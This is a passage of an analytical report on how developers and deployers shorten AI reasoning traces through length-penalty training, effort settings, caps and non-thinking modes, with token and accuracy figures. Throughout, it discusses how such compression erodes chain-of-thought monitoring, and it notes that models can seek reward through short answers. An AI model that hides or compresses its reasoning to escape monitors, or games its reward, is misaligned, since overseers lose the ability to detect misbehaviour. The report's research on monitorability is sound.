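The fivefold gap in token use that Du and colleagues emphasise, between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, depends on running GPT-5.2 at its low-effort setting. At high effort, GPT-5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens (19,541) and its accuracy rose to 66%. DeepSeek-V3.2 used only 1.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 at high effort, but its accuracy was much lower (43.5%).

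In the same test, DeepSeek-V3.2 was behind OpenAI's newest model but level with closed models from earlier in the year. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high effort, had the same accuracy as DeepSeek-V3.2 and used almost exactly as many tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 20% more tokens and was slightly less accurate than either.

The comparison also depends on the choice of problems. On the earlier version of the benchmark, which used easier maths, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-30B averaged 4,139 tokens at 83% accuracy, according to Du, Kang and colleagues. That was 14% more tokens than GPT-5, which averaged 3,642 at 78% accuracy.

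### Token counts in 2026

More recent counts show that the gap depends heavily on which closed firm one picks, though they don't show that it has disappeared. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved maths problems. The table gives results for seven of the models tested, all at their highest effort setting.

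| Model | Weights | Problems solved | Average tokens, all problems | Average tokens, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3 | 22,200 | 16,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 13 | 37,100 | 18,400 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3 | 48,400 | Not reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 1 | 58,900 | 43,500 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 2 | 61,300 | 18,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 3 | 61,800 | 24,700 |
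| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 3 | 80,300 | 43,800 |

The open-weight models generated 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated more than any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 generated about the same number on the problems they solved, but GLM-5.1 solved only two, so this is weak evidence. When GLM-5.1 failed, it averaged 62,100 tokens, compared with 39,900 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

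In the open-weight models' traces, a larger share of tokens was used for exploring new approaches in failed attempts than in successful ones, and a smaller share for planning and checking. A developer might therefore shorten its average trace considerably by training the model to give up sooner, without changing the reasoning behind its correct answers.

Artificial Analysis counts the tokens models use on its Intelligence Index, which covers a broader mix of tasks. *Kimi K2.6* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in April, Moonshot's model used about 160 million reasoning tokens to complete the index, compared with about 110 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 190 million for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 190 million output tokens, and the smaller V4 Flash produced 240 million. V4 Pro was among the most token-intensive models that Artificial Analysis (2026)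 had tested.

OpenAI then widened its lead with GPT-5.5, which came out the same month and used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If reasoning tokens fell by the same proportion, Kimi K2.6 used about 2.4 times as many of them as GPT-5.5, compared with 1.5 times as many as GPT-5.4.

The claim that closed models keep using fewer tokens mainly describes OpenAI. Anthropic's token use has risen at least once, when Claude Opus 4.5 used about 50% more tokens than Opus 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 still used fewer tokens on the index than its contemporaries, with 48 million against 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro.

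Closed models may differ more from one another in reasoning length than they do from open-weight ones. In *ThermoQA* (2026), a test of thermodynamics problems, a Claude Opus model averaged 53,000 tokens on the hardest questions, while Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 4 stayed below 3,000 with accuracy about six percentage points lower. This twentyfold gap may be overstated because the test counted thinking tokens only where a developer's service reported them, so some of Gemini's and Grok's reasoning could be missing from the count.

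Models from smaller developers outside China also tend to produce long outputs, which supports the argument that a lack of money leads to longer reasoning traces. In *GardenBench* (2026), models from the Canadian developer Cohere, and from Alibaba and Moonshot, used more output tokens than American models. Cohere's Command A+ averaged over 10,000 tokens and reached 47% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 matched the accuracy of Moonshot's Kimi K2 with fewer than 1,000 tokens, while Kimi K2 used over 3,000, though Kimi K2 is a much older model.

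Mistral, whose Magistral models wrote the most in 2025, was again at the top in October 2026. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 26 models as agents that read reports on cyberattacks and write rules for detecting them. Among the ten best models, Mistral-Large-4 wrote the most over 50 tasks, with 1.59 million tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the least, with 313,000. Their scores were the same to two decimal places. (Mistral had announced the model's weights but not yet published them.)

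Total output only roughly indicates the length of the reasoning in this kind of work, because an agent also writes commands and answers. Reasoning made up 63% of Mistral-Large-4's output but only 12% of the output of GLM-5.2, another leading open-weight model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose traces are encrypted, Garg and colleagues subtracted the reported reasoning tokens from the total and found that the remainder matched the visible text. OpenAI's token counts are therefore consistent, but the figure for hidden reasoning still depends on OpenAI's own reporting.

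Developers also have less reason to worry about the length of a trace when models work as agents. Agents reread a growing transcript at every turn, so output was only 1.1% to 3.2% of the tokens the models processed. Output's share of the bill is larger because output tokens cost more than input tokens, but the price per token mattered far more than how much a model wrote. GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5, yet its run cost $2 and Claude's cost $50.

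A comparison from September 2026 suggests that the gap in token use with OpenAI can still be very large. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra at low effort a score of 46 at $0.82 per task, and Kimi K3 at maximum effort a score of 44 at $2.00. K3's list prices for fresh input, cached input and output are each 30% of Astra's, so its 2.4 times higher cost implies that it processed about eight times as many tokens, assuming the same mix of reading and writing. With both models at maximum effort, the same calculation gives a factor of two, and Astra scores nine points higher. These token totals include everything the models read, so they don't isolate the reasoning traces.

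However, at least two Chinese developers of open-weight models are now trying to reduce token use, as OpenAI did earlier. Kimi K3 used 132 million output tokens on the index in July, 21% fewer than the 166 million used by Kimi K2.6, and scored 13 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek has also promised that V4.1-Flash will use fewer tokens per task.

### Whether shorter traces mean compression

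The argument is about which developers choose to shorten traces, but much of this evidence concerns how long the traces are. A better model may write less because it finds the right approach sooner, even if its developer never used a length penalty, so token counts alone can't show whether the developer chose to shorten the traces.

A shorter trace doesn't always save computation either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that token counts don't measure computation. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and K3 uses about 104 billion. K3 wrote a fifth less, but by the formula above it needed about 2.6 times as many operations. Moonshot raised the price of a million output tokens from $4 to $15. OpenAI also doubled its price per token with GPT-5.5, so the index cost about 20% more to run despite the shorter outputs.

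In both cases the developer charged more for a stronger model that wrote less. One wouldn't expect this from a firm cutting text to save money, so it weakens the claim that cost pressure led the leading firms to compress first. The claim has more support in the case of gpt-oss, whose clipped notes and single check do look like the result of training for brevity.

Long traces may also be a reason to expect developers to compress them later. A developer whose model uses hundreds of tokens to name the capital of Australia can cut most of them without losing accuracy, and has a strong reason to if it is short of chips. Open-weight developers wasted more tokens this way in 2025 than OpenAI did, so they had more to gain from learning to cut them.

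## How open-weight developers train models to reason in fewer tokens

Open-weight developers can cut these wasted tokens with reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that tends to make traces long. The model writes several responses to a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each response a number called a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct response of 20,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 2,000, so training doesn't discourage unnecessary length.

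A developer can train a model to reason in fewer tokens by cutting off long responses, asking for a particular length in the prompt, or rewarding a response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. All of these methods use the number of tokens, regardless of their content.

### Cutting long responses off

The simplest method is a hard cap. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used this reward, where L is the cap in tokens:

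reward = 1 if the correct answer appears within the first L tokens, otherwise 0

With a cap of 4,000 tokens, a correct response of 4,500 tokens gets no reward, because the training program discards everything after the cap, including the answer. Correct responses below the cap all get a reward of 1, whether they use 500 tokens or 3,900, so a hard cap doesn't reward the model for shortening traces that already fit.

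Hou and colleagues also included the token limit in the model's prompt and lowered it in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they kept the version with the shortest outputs, provided it had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's accuracy on a set of older competition problems. The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
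|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The only model that became more accurate, which had been trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's outputs, was also the only one with no previous reinforcement learning. Its improvement may therefore come from the extra training rather than from shorter reasoning. DeepScaleR, which is the same small model after another group trained it with reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points.

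The models still exceeded the cap on hard problems. After training with a final cap of 2,000 tokens, the first model in the table averaged 5,631 tokens on the 2024 AIME. This is mildly good news for oversight because it suggests that a cap doesn't stop a model from writing at length when a problem requires it.

A cap also reduces the compute needed for training, because the model stops generating when it reaches the limit. A developer short of chips might use one for that reason alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a small token budget during training shortened outputs only marginally. Hou and colleagues got much larger cuts, possibly because they set their caps far below the models' usual output lengths and stated the limit in the prompt.

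### Asking for a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to write as much as the prompt asks for. They added "Think for n tokens" to each problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct response that is 1,000 tokens longer than requested gets a reward of 0.7. After this training, the model's average response length was within about 3% of the requested length on maths problems, but was off by 20–40% on subjects outside its training.

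The method lets whoever writes the prompt choose the length, and it doesn't teach the model to be brief. If the prompt specifies 3,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 1,000, the reward falls to 0.4. Training therefore favours padding, which costs money and gives an overseer more text to read but no more reasoning.

Aggarwal and Welleck dealt with this by continuing the training with a maximum length in place of an exact one:

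reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (α × (maximum length − actual length) + 0.5)

The program keeps the second bracket between 0 and 1. A correct response at the maximum length gets a reward of 0.5, a shorter one gets more, and a longer one gets less the longer it is. If α is again 0.0003 and the maximum is 2,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,000 tokens gets 0.8 and one of 3,000 gets 0.2. This version matched the accuracy of a comparable model trained without length targets, sometimes using half as many tokens as the exact-length version.

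Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of trace length, so each halving of the trace lowers accuracy by about the same number of points. Cutting a trace from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 saves 2,000 tokens, while cutting it from 1,000 to 500 loses as much accuracy and saves only 500. A developer that cares about both cost and accuracy should therefore stop cutting well before the trace is gone, at least on problems like these.

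### Competing with other responses

Moonshot used a relative penalty for Kimi k1.5, one of its early reasoning models. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) sets out the formula. L is the length of a response, and Lmin and Lmax are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to the same problem:

score = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) ÷ (Lmax − Lmin)

For a correct answer, the length term equals the score. For a wrong answer, it equals the score or zero, whichever is smaller, so a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The program adds the length term to the reward for correctness.

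Suppose the model writes four responses to a problem. The shortest, at 1,000 tokens, is wrong, and the others, at 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, are correct. Before the length term, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Length | Answer | Score | Length term | Total reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 2,000 | Correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.56 |
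| 3,000 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.31 |
| 5,000 | Correct | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.19 |

The longest response is correct, but its reward is below average, so training makes the model less likely to produce it. Without the length term, its reward would have been 0.25 above average.

The formula sets no fixed limit. If a hard problem takes the model around 20,000 tokens every time, the penalty only compares those long attempts with each other. This protects long reasoning on hard problems better than a low cap does.

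But a short wrong response can lower the length terms of the correct ones. In the example, the wrong response is the shortest. Without it, the shortest response would have 2,000 tokens, and the length term of the 3,000-token response would rise from 0 to 0.17.

One very long response can also make the length terms of the others nearly equal. With correct responses of 2,000, 3,000 and 30,000 tokens, the length terms are 0.5, 0.46 and −0.5, so the model learns almost no preference for 2,000 tokens over 3,000. *ERR+* (2026) tries to reduce this effect by comparing each response with the group's average length and squeezing extreme values into a fixed range.

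### How a length penalty can make a model stop reasoning

A length penalty can drastically reduce both the length of a model's responses and its accuracy, as *Think Right* (2025) found in an early experiment that simply favoured shorter responses.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 40% of the time when it reasons at length and 10% of the time when it guesses immediately. The guess is always the shortest response and the long attempt is always the longest. Under the Kimi formula, a correct guess gets a reward of 1.5 and a wrong one gets 0, for an average of 0.15. A correct long attempt gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5, for an average of −0.1.

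Training would then teach the model to guess, and the trace would disappear on problems of this kind. If the developer gives the length term half as much weight, reasoning narrowly wins, by 0.15 to 0.125. A fairly small change in one setting therefore decides whether the model reasons at all. (None of this describes how Kimi k1.5 turned out.)

One remedy is to ignore the length of wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty by Arora and Zanette that does this:

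reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × f)

Here f lies between 0 and 1 and grows as a response gets longer than the average correct response to the same problem. The strength of the penalty is set by α. A wrong answer receives no reward, whatever its length. With α at 0.5, the long attempts in the example receive an average reward of at least 0.2 and the guesses at most 0.1, so the model keeps reasoning.

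*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared applying a length reward only to correct answers with applying it to all answers. Limiting the reward to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses, while rewarding short wrong answers encouraged longer outputs. The proposed explanation is that a short wrong answer and a long correct one end up with similar rewards, which makes the signal to be brief less clear.

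*Learn to Reason Efficiently* warns that Kimi k1.5's reward formula may lead a model to seek reward by giving short answers. The warning seems too strong for short wrong answers, which get no bonus under the formula. It fits long wrong answers better, since the model can reduce its penalty by stopping sooner.

Accuracy can also stay steady as responses get shorter, then drop suddenly. Hou and colleagues cut QwQ-32B's average response on the 2024 AIME from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 while keeping its accuracy close to the original, but accuracy fell sharply when they cut responses below a certain length. A developer can find this point only by training and testing. Hou and colleagues left further tuning of the model to others because the computation was too expensive.

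### How Nvidia repaired the hard cap

Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argue in *DLER* that people have misidentified the cause of these losses, and that a plain hard cap works well if the developer fixes how the model learns from its rewards. They found three faults in the usual procedure.

One is noise in the rewards. When a cap cuts off many responses, a reward of zero often means that the model ran out of space, so it is weak evidence of unsound reasoning. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides each response's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards within that group. With only 16 responses per problem, the estimate of the spread is unreliable, and tighter caps make it worse. Liu and colleagues instead calculated the spread over the whole batch of 512 problems, which raised accuracy by around 3% at about the same response length.

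Another fault is that the training algorithm can ignore words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which a model often uses when it changes its approach. To keep training stable, the algorithm ignores a token if its probability has already changed too much. This affects only about 1% of tokens, but many of them are these words. Ignoring them makes the responses more alike, and the model tries fewer new approaches. Liu and colleagues raised the limit on increases in probability, which let these words count in training.

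The last fault is that the model learns very little from many problems. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half the problems earned zero, mostly because the cap cut them off. Later, about 40% of the problems were so easy that every response earned full reward. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds and drew new problems until the batch was full. Without this step, the model's responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, about half the 4,000 that the cap allowed.

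With all three fixes and a cap of 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs used an average of 2,405 tokens, down from 7,747. Its accuracy rose on all five maths benchmarks, though by only 0.2 points on the AIME. A 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 10,499 tokens to 2,466.

Here the smaller model shortened its responses more, by 77% against 69%, although one might expect smaller models to shorten less because they need more steps to reach an answer. Hou and colleagues' results don't follow size either, since their two 1.5-billion-parameter models shortened by 65% and 43% and their 32-billion-parameter model by 49%. In both sets of experiments, the models that started with the longest responses shortened the most, and all the models finished at fairly similar lengths. The cap and the amount of waste seem to matter more than the model's size, at least among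 models this small.

Liu and colleagues also tried several other length penalties with their repairs, including the one from L1. Each struck a different balance between response length and accuracy, and none beat the others on both. If this holds for larger models, developers can shorten traces with whichever penalty is cheapest to train with.

### What the training costs

Nvidia's experiment allows a rough cost estimate. Liu and colleagues trained the larger model for 450 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 responses per problem, or about 3.7 million responses in total. At no more than 4,000 tokens per response, the model generated at most 14.7 billion tokens. That many tokens would cost about $29,000 at the rate of $2 per million used in earlier examples.

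This figure leaves out the discarded problems and the cost of updating the model. A leading open-weight model would also need a looser cap, because people use it for much harder tasks, and the developer might need several attempts to find the right setting. Still, the figure is much closer to $50,000 than to $500,000, the two amounts in the earlier example, so the cost of training may not hold a poorer developer back for long.

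Published methods lower the cost further. Naver, a South Korean developer, used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's length rewards in HyperCLOVA X THINK about three months after their paper came out. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the maximum-length reward. Aggarwal and Welleck had used 820 steps in total in their own experiment, which was much smaller.

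A developer may also use the time saved to generate more attempts. Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter model, trained to reason in fewer tokens, took 24 seconds to answer an AIME question on one chip, compared with 93 seconds for the original. Liu and colleagues then had the new model write 256 responses to each question at once. This took 85 seconds, and at least one response was correct for 83% of the questions. The original needed 221 seconds and 16 responses to reach the same percentage.

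At the models' average lengths, though, 256 short responses contain about 827,000 tokens and 16 long ones about 212,000. The shortened model was quicker because it wrote its responses side by side, but it produced nearly four times as much text. A monitor would have more to read, even though each trace was shorter. (The developer would also need some way of telling which of the 256 answers was correct.)

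### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Other researchers adjust the length penalty to the difficulty of the problem. Easy problems need little reasoning, so a developer can penalize length heavily on those and only lightly on hard ones.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) judges difficulty by how many of the model's responses are correct. For a correct response, the strength of the penalty is:

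strength = α × (1 − e^(−α × c))

In this formula, c is the number of correct responses to the problem and α is a setting. The program multiplies the strength by how far the response is above or below the average length of the correct ones. If α is 0.2 and the model writes 16 responses, the strength is 0.19 when all of them are correct and 0.07 when only two are. The pressure to shorten responses is therefore nearly three times as great on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves twice in 16 tries. A response that exceeds the maximum length earns −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer.

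*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* uses a simpler rule that rewards brevity only on problems the model solves often enough. This shortened responses significantly with little change in accuracy. Zhu and Li describe a method by Su and Cardie that adjusts the length penalty during training as the model's accuracy changes.

*Think Right* sets a floor on the length reward. Past a certain length, a correct response loses nothing more by being longer, so the model can use as many tokens as a hard problem needs. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* scales the reward according to length instead of subtracting a penalty, as other methods do. If a wrong answer earns zero, it still earns zero after scaling, so the model gains nothing by shortening it.

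Nvidia's version halves the cap to 2,000 tokens for problems the model gets right at least half the time. This made the 7-billion-parameter model's responses another 10% shorter, but its accuracy on the AIME fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

These methods preserve accuracy by shortening the reasoning trace most on easy problems, where the model needs it least. A developer that chose its length penalty by accuracy alone would have no warning if the trace lost information useful to a monitor.

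### What the shorter traces lose

To see what this training removes, Liu and colleagues split their model's AIME responses into steps at each blank line. The original model averaged 461 steps per response, at 34 tokens each, and the version trained for brevity averaged 118 steps of 29 tokens. Nearly all of the saving came from writing fewer steps rather than shorter ones.

Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, which fell from 736 steps to 131, while correct ones fell from 245 to 108. When the original model couldn't solve a problem, it kept generating steps, sometimes in near-endless loops. The model trained to reason more briefly stopped much sooner. That saves a lot of money and probably removes little of value on a maths problem. But on a task where a model might misbehave, an overseer could want to read exactly this kind of reasoning, such as a long series of failed attempts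 followed by a dubious shortcut.

The two methods affect expressions of doubt differently. Hou and colleagues found that words of hesitation and self-correction became much rarer per thousand tokens, checking became slightly rarer, and words linked to calculation became slightly more common. In Nvidia's model, words such as "Wait" and "However" fell from 207 to 51 per response, but their number per step stayed about the same. That fits with Nvidia's decision to let those words count in training.

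Hou and colleagues also tested whether the shortened traces were still readable by measuring their perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more accurately. For the first model in their table, perplexity was 1.91 before training and 1.90 after, and the other two models' figures also changed little. The sample traces they published are easy to follow, with one check where the original had several.

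This is reasonable evidence that a hard token cap doesn't make maths reasoning unintelligible to other models. It is weaker evidence about legibility in general, because the judge was a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family, closely related to the models whose traces it judged. Perplexity also can't detect missing steps, so it doesn't show whether a monitor would catch less.

### What developers disclose

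Most of these results come from researchers who retrained small models to test a method. It is harder to find out what developers do to the models they sell.

Naver gives the clearest account, reporting that it trained HyperCLOVA X THINK to control its output length for "practical and flexible deployment" of models that are expensive to run. The training prompts specified limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and the maximum-length stage was meant to make responses as short as possible within those limits. Naver is well outside the leading group of developers and used a length penalty because reasoning is expensive, which fits the worry that poorer developers will compress reasoning to cut costs.

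When Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with reinforcement learning, it set a maximum number of tokens per response for each type of task. It cut off and penalized any response that went over. Moonshot's stated reason was that, outside reasoning tasks, the benefits of longer responses often don't justify the cost. Kimi K2's reputation for harsh length penalties is only partly deserved. Moonshot enforced the limits strictly, but it didn't publish them, so we can't tell how harsh they were.

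Kimi K2 is also a poor example of compressed reasoning. Moonshot presented the original K2 as a model that answers without a long reasoning trace, and compared it with other models that had their reasoning switched off. The cap kept its answers short, but there was no long trace to remove. Kimi K2 Thinking is a later, different model, and the original K2's training doesn't show how Moonshot trained it.

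DeepSeek (2026) says in its model card for V4 that the model is meant to balance reasoning ability with output length, making it suitable for everyday use. The card lists three reasoning modes but doesn't mention a length penalty. DeepSeek may still have used one in training, since the card is short and includes little about how V4 was trained.

The table compares these disclosures with experiments Nvidia ran on existing models. Those experiments don't show how Nvidia trains its own Nemotron models for release.

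| Developer | Model | Method | Reported saving in tokens | Checks on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X THINK | Length stated in the prompt, exact and then maximum | No figure given with the method | None described with the method |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Cap and penalty, set by type of task | "Significantly" better token efficiency, no figure | None described with the method |
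| DeepSeek | V4 | Silent on length penalties | Silent | Silent |
| Nvidia (experiment) | 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Hard cap with repaired training | 69% | Counts of steps and hesitation words |

Developers who explain why they train models to reason in fewer tokens cite cost or practical use. This supports the link between expensive tokens and compressed reasoning, but it can't show that poorer developers started first, because closed developers usually say less about their training. The short reasoning of gpt-oss suggests that OpenAI was also working on reducing reasoning length by mid-2025.

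The checks are also limited. Nvidia's counts show how much text the model removed and roughly what kind, but they don't measure whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour. A developer could use any of these methods, find that the model's accuracy held steady, and release it without knowing how its monitorability had changed.

Open weights let other people do the same training after release. Liu and colleagues tried it on Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, using only public maths problems instead of the model's original training data. Responses became 54% shorter, but accuracy on the AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, probably because the public problems were too easy for such a capable model.

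They recovered the loss without further training by taking the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them down to 70% and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on the AIME and still wrote 46% fewer tokens than the original. A company that can download a model and afford a modest training run could therefore shorten the model's reasoning considerably, even if the original developer had chosen to leave it long.

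## How cost-sensitive deployers shorten or remove reasoning

A company that runs someone else's model can often shorten the model's reasoning without any training or the original developer's agreement. Adding a line to the prompt or changing a setting may be enough. A deployer that uses a hosted model can change only what the host allows, while one that has downloaded the weights can change anything. The table lists the main options in order of how much readable reasoning they leave.

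| Change | What the deployer needs | Reasoning that stays readable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for brevity | A line in the prompt | Most of the trace |
| Lower the effort level | A setting | A shorter but finished trace |
| Cap the tokens | A setting | The beginning of any long trace |
| Retrain with a length penalty | The weights, chips and practice problems | Anything from most of the trace to very little |
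| Switch to a non-thinking mode | A setting | None |
| Distil into a model with latent reasoning | Chips and a larger model to copy | None |

Distillation can also preserve the reasoning trace if the smaller model learns to copy the larger one's written reasoning, as the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did.

With either a non-thinking mode or latent reasoning, an overseer sees only the answer. A model in a non-thinking mode does little intermediate work, but one that uses latent reasoning still works through the problem where the overseer can't see it.

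### Prompts, effort levels and caps

Asking a model to be brief shortens its reasoning modestly. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-14B to reason concisely within a stated number of tokens, and its traces became 12–17% shorter. The size of the limit hardly mattered. On graduate-level science questions, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. Telling the model to be concise and prioritize an early, usable answer had a larger effect, cutting the median on a broader set of exam questions from 1,083 tokens to 679.

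Lowering the effort level can cut much more, by about three-quarters for GPT-5.2. It also lets the model finish its reasoning, which matters for accuracy. Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss models with high-effort traces cut off at the same length. The finished traces led to answers that were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. High-effort reasoning could still do better if it were not cut off.

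A cap stops the trace at a fixed length, closes the reasoning section and makes the model answer. Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B this way on the exam questions, reading each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. Accuracy was 76.8% with the full trace, 76.6% with a cap of 8,192 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 60.0% with 512 and 50.4% with no reasoning at all.

The median trace on these questions was about 1,000 tokens, so a 2,048-token cap leaves most traces whole. The six points of lost accuracy come from the questions on which the model reasons longest. An overseer would therefore lose text mainly on the harder questions, where the cap cuts off the part in which the model would have reached its answer.

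### DeepSeek-V4's effort levels

DeepSeek's V4 offers a choice of reasoning length through three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the different modes, each with its own length penalty and its own limit on how much text it could handle. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten specialists. In DeepSeek's reasoning tests, the limits were 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max.

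In DeepSeek's Non-think mode, the reasoning section closes before the model writes anything in it, so the model goes straight to the answer. In Max mode, DeepSeek adds an instruction to write out the whole deliberation, "documenting every intermediate step, considered alternative, and rejected hypothesis". This covers nearly everything an overseer would want to see, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will write it all down.

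Max mode is also the most demanding to run. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the model on one's own chips, recommends allowing for at least 393,216 tokens so that the reasoning trace isn't cut off. A deployer short of memory may not be able to allow for that many.

The guide's sample code also makes Non-think the easiest mode to use. The Non-think request needs no reasoning settings, while a programmer has to add two to get a trace. Someone who copies the first example could run the model without readable reasoning and never have chosen to.

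DeepSeek suggests Non-think for routine tasks and low-risk decisions, and High for planning and complex problems. If deployers followed this advice, traces would disappear mostly where mistakes do little harm. But the setting does not restrict Non-think to low-risk requests, and switching off a long trace saves money on risky requests too.

The later V4.1-Flash offers finer control. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the model's prompt format, which expresses reasoning effort as a number from 1 to 100. A deployer can lower the number gradually and stop when customers notice worse answers, but customers wouldn't notice if a monitor had started to miss things.

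### How Alibaba trained a shopping model to reason without text

Alibaba has gone further and removed the written reasoning from a model meant for phones. Its shopping app, Taobao, tries to predict what a user will search for next. For example, someone who has just bought hiking shoes might want hiking socks. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how Alibaba's engineers trained a model to make these predictions on the user's device.

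Running the model on the phone keeps the shopping history there and can make the app more responsive. But phones have limited memory and battery power, and every reasoning token uses time and energy. The engineers' software already shortens the input by reducing about 300 recorded actions to around 25 and describing them in 100 to 300 tokens, so the reasoning is the main thing left to cut.

One study tested which parts of the reasoning were useful by giving a model rationales that covered five stages, which were understanding the task, picking out evidence, listing possible intentions, comparing them and deciding. The correct search query was hidden wherever it appeared. Measured from 0 to 1 by overlap with the query the user typed, the model scored 0.228 with no rationale, 0.310 with all five stages and 0.315 with the evidence alone.

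The full rationale helped by 0.085 on inputs that another model had judged to need reasoning, compared with 0.023 on the rest. The list of possible intentions added almost nothing overall, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would cut it first, even though an auditor might well want to read the alternatives a model considered.

The engineers then tried a plain length penalty, which reduced the reward for every long trace regardless of the query's quality. This seemed to work at first, with a median trace of 6 tokens and a quality score of 72.8%. As training continued, the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%, slightly below its starting level. The queries still sounded natural, and an automated judge rated their wording above that of a model trained for quality alone, but they no longer followed from what the user had done.

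During this run, the model went through a phase of writing a single token of reasoning. To check whether that token encoded a whole thought, the engineers tried deleting it, which lowered quality by 11 points, and replacing it with a shuffled one, which changed almost nothing. The token seems to have marked the switch from reasoning to answering, and its content didn't matter.

To fix the penalty, the engineers counted length only among good answers. The model writes several answers for each input, and a scoring program that doesn't know the length of the trace rates each predicted query from 0 to 1. Answers above a threshold qualify. The program then sets a token budget for that input, based on the shorter of the qualifying traces, and calculates the reward for each qualifying answer:

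reward = quality × e^(−λ × excess)

The excess is the number of tokens over the budget, divided by the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that doesn't qualify gets its quality score as its reward, whatever its length. An invalid output, such as an empty query, gets −1.

The table uses invented numbers to compare this reward with a plain penalty of 0.02 per token. The threshold is 0.6, the budget is 20 tokens and λ is 0.2.

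| Trace length | Quality | Reward with plain penalty | Reward with quality threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 tokens | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40 tokens | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 |

With the plain penalty, the poor answer with a 5-token trace scores higher than the good one with a 40-token trace. With the threshold, both good answers score higher than the poor one, and the shorter good answer scores highest. Shortening a trace that is already under the budget doesn't raise the score. But the budget depends on the model's own recent answers, so it tends to shrink as the traces get shorter.

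The engineers added these repairs one at a time, starting from the same model in each case.

| Reward | Median trace (tokens) | Query quality | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52 | 65.5% | 8.5% |
| Quality only | 62 | 73.2% | 3.6% |
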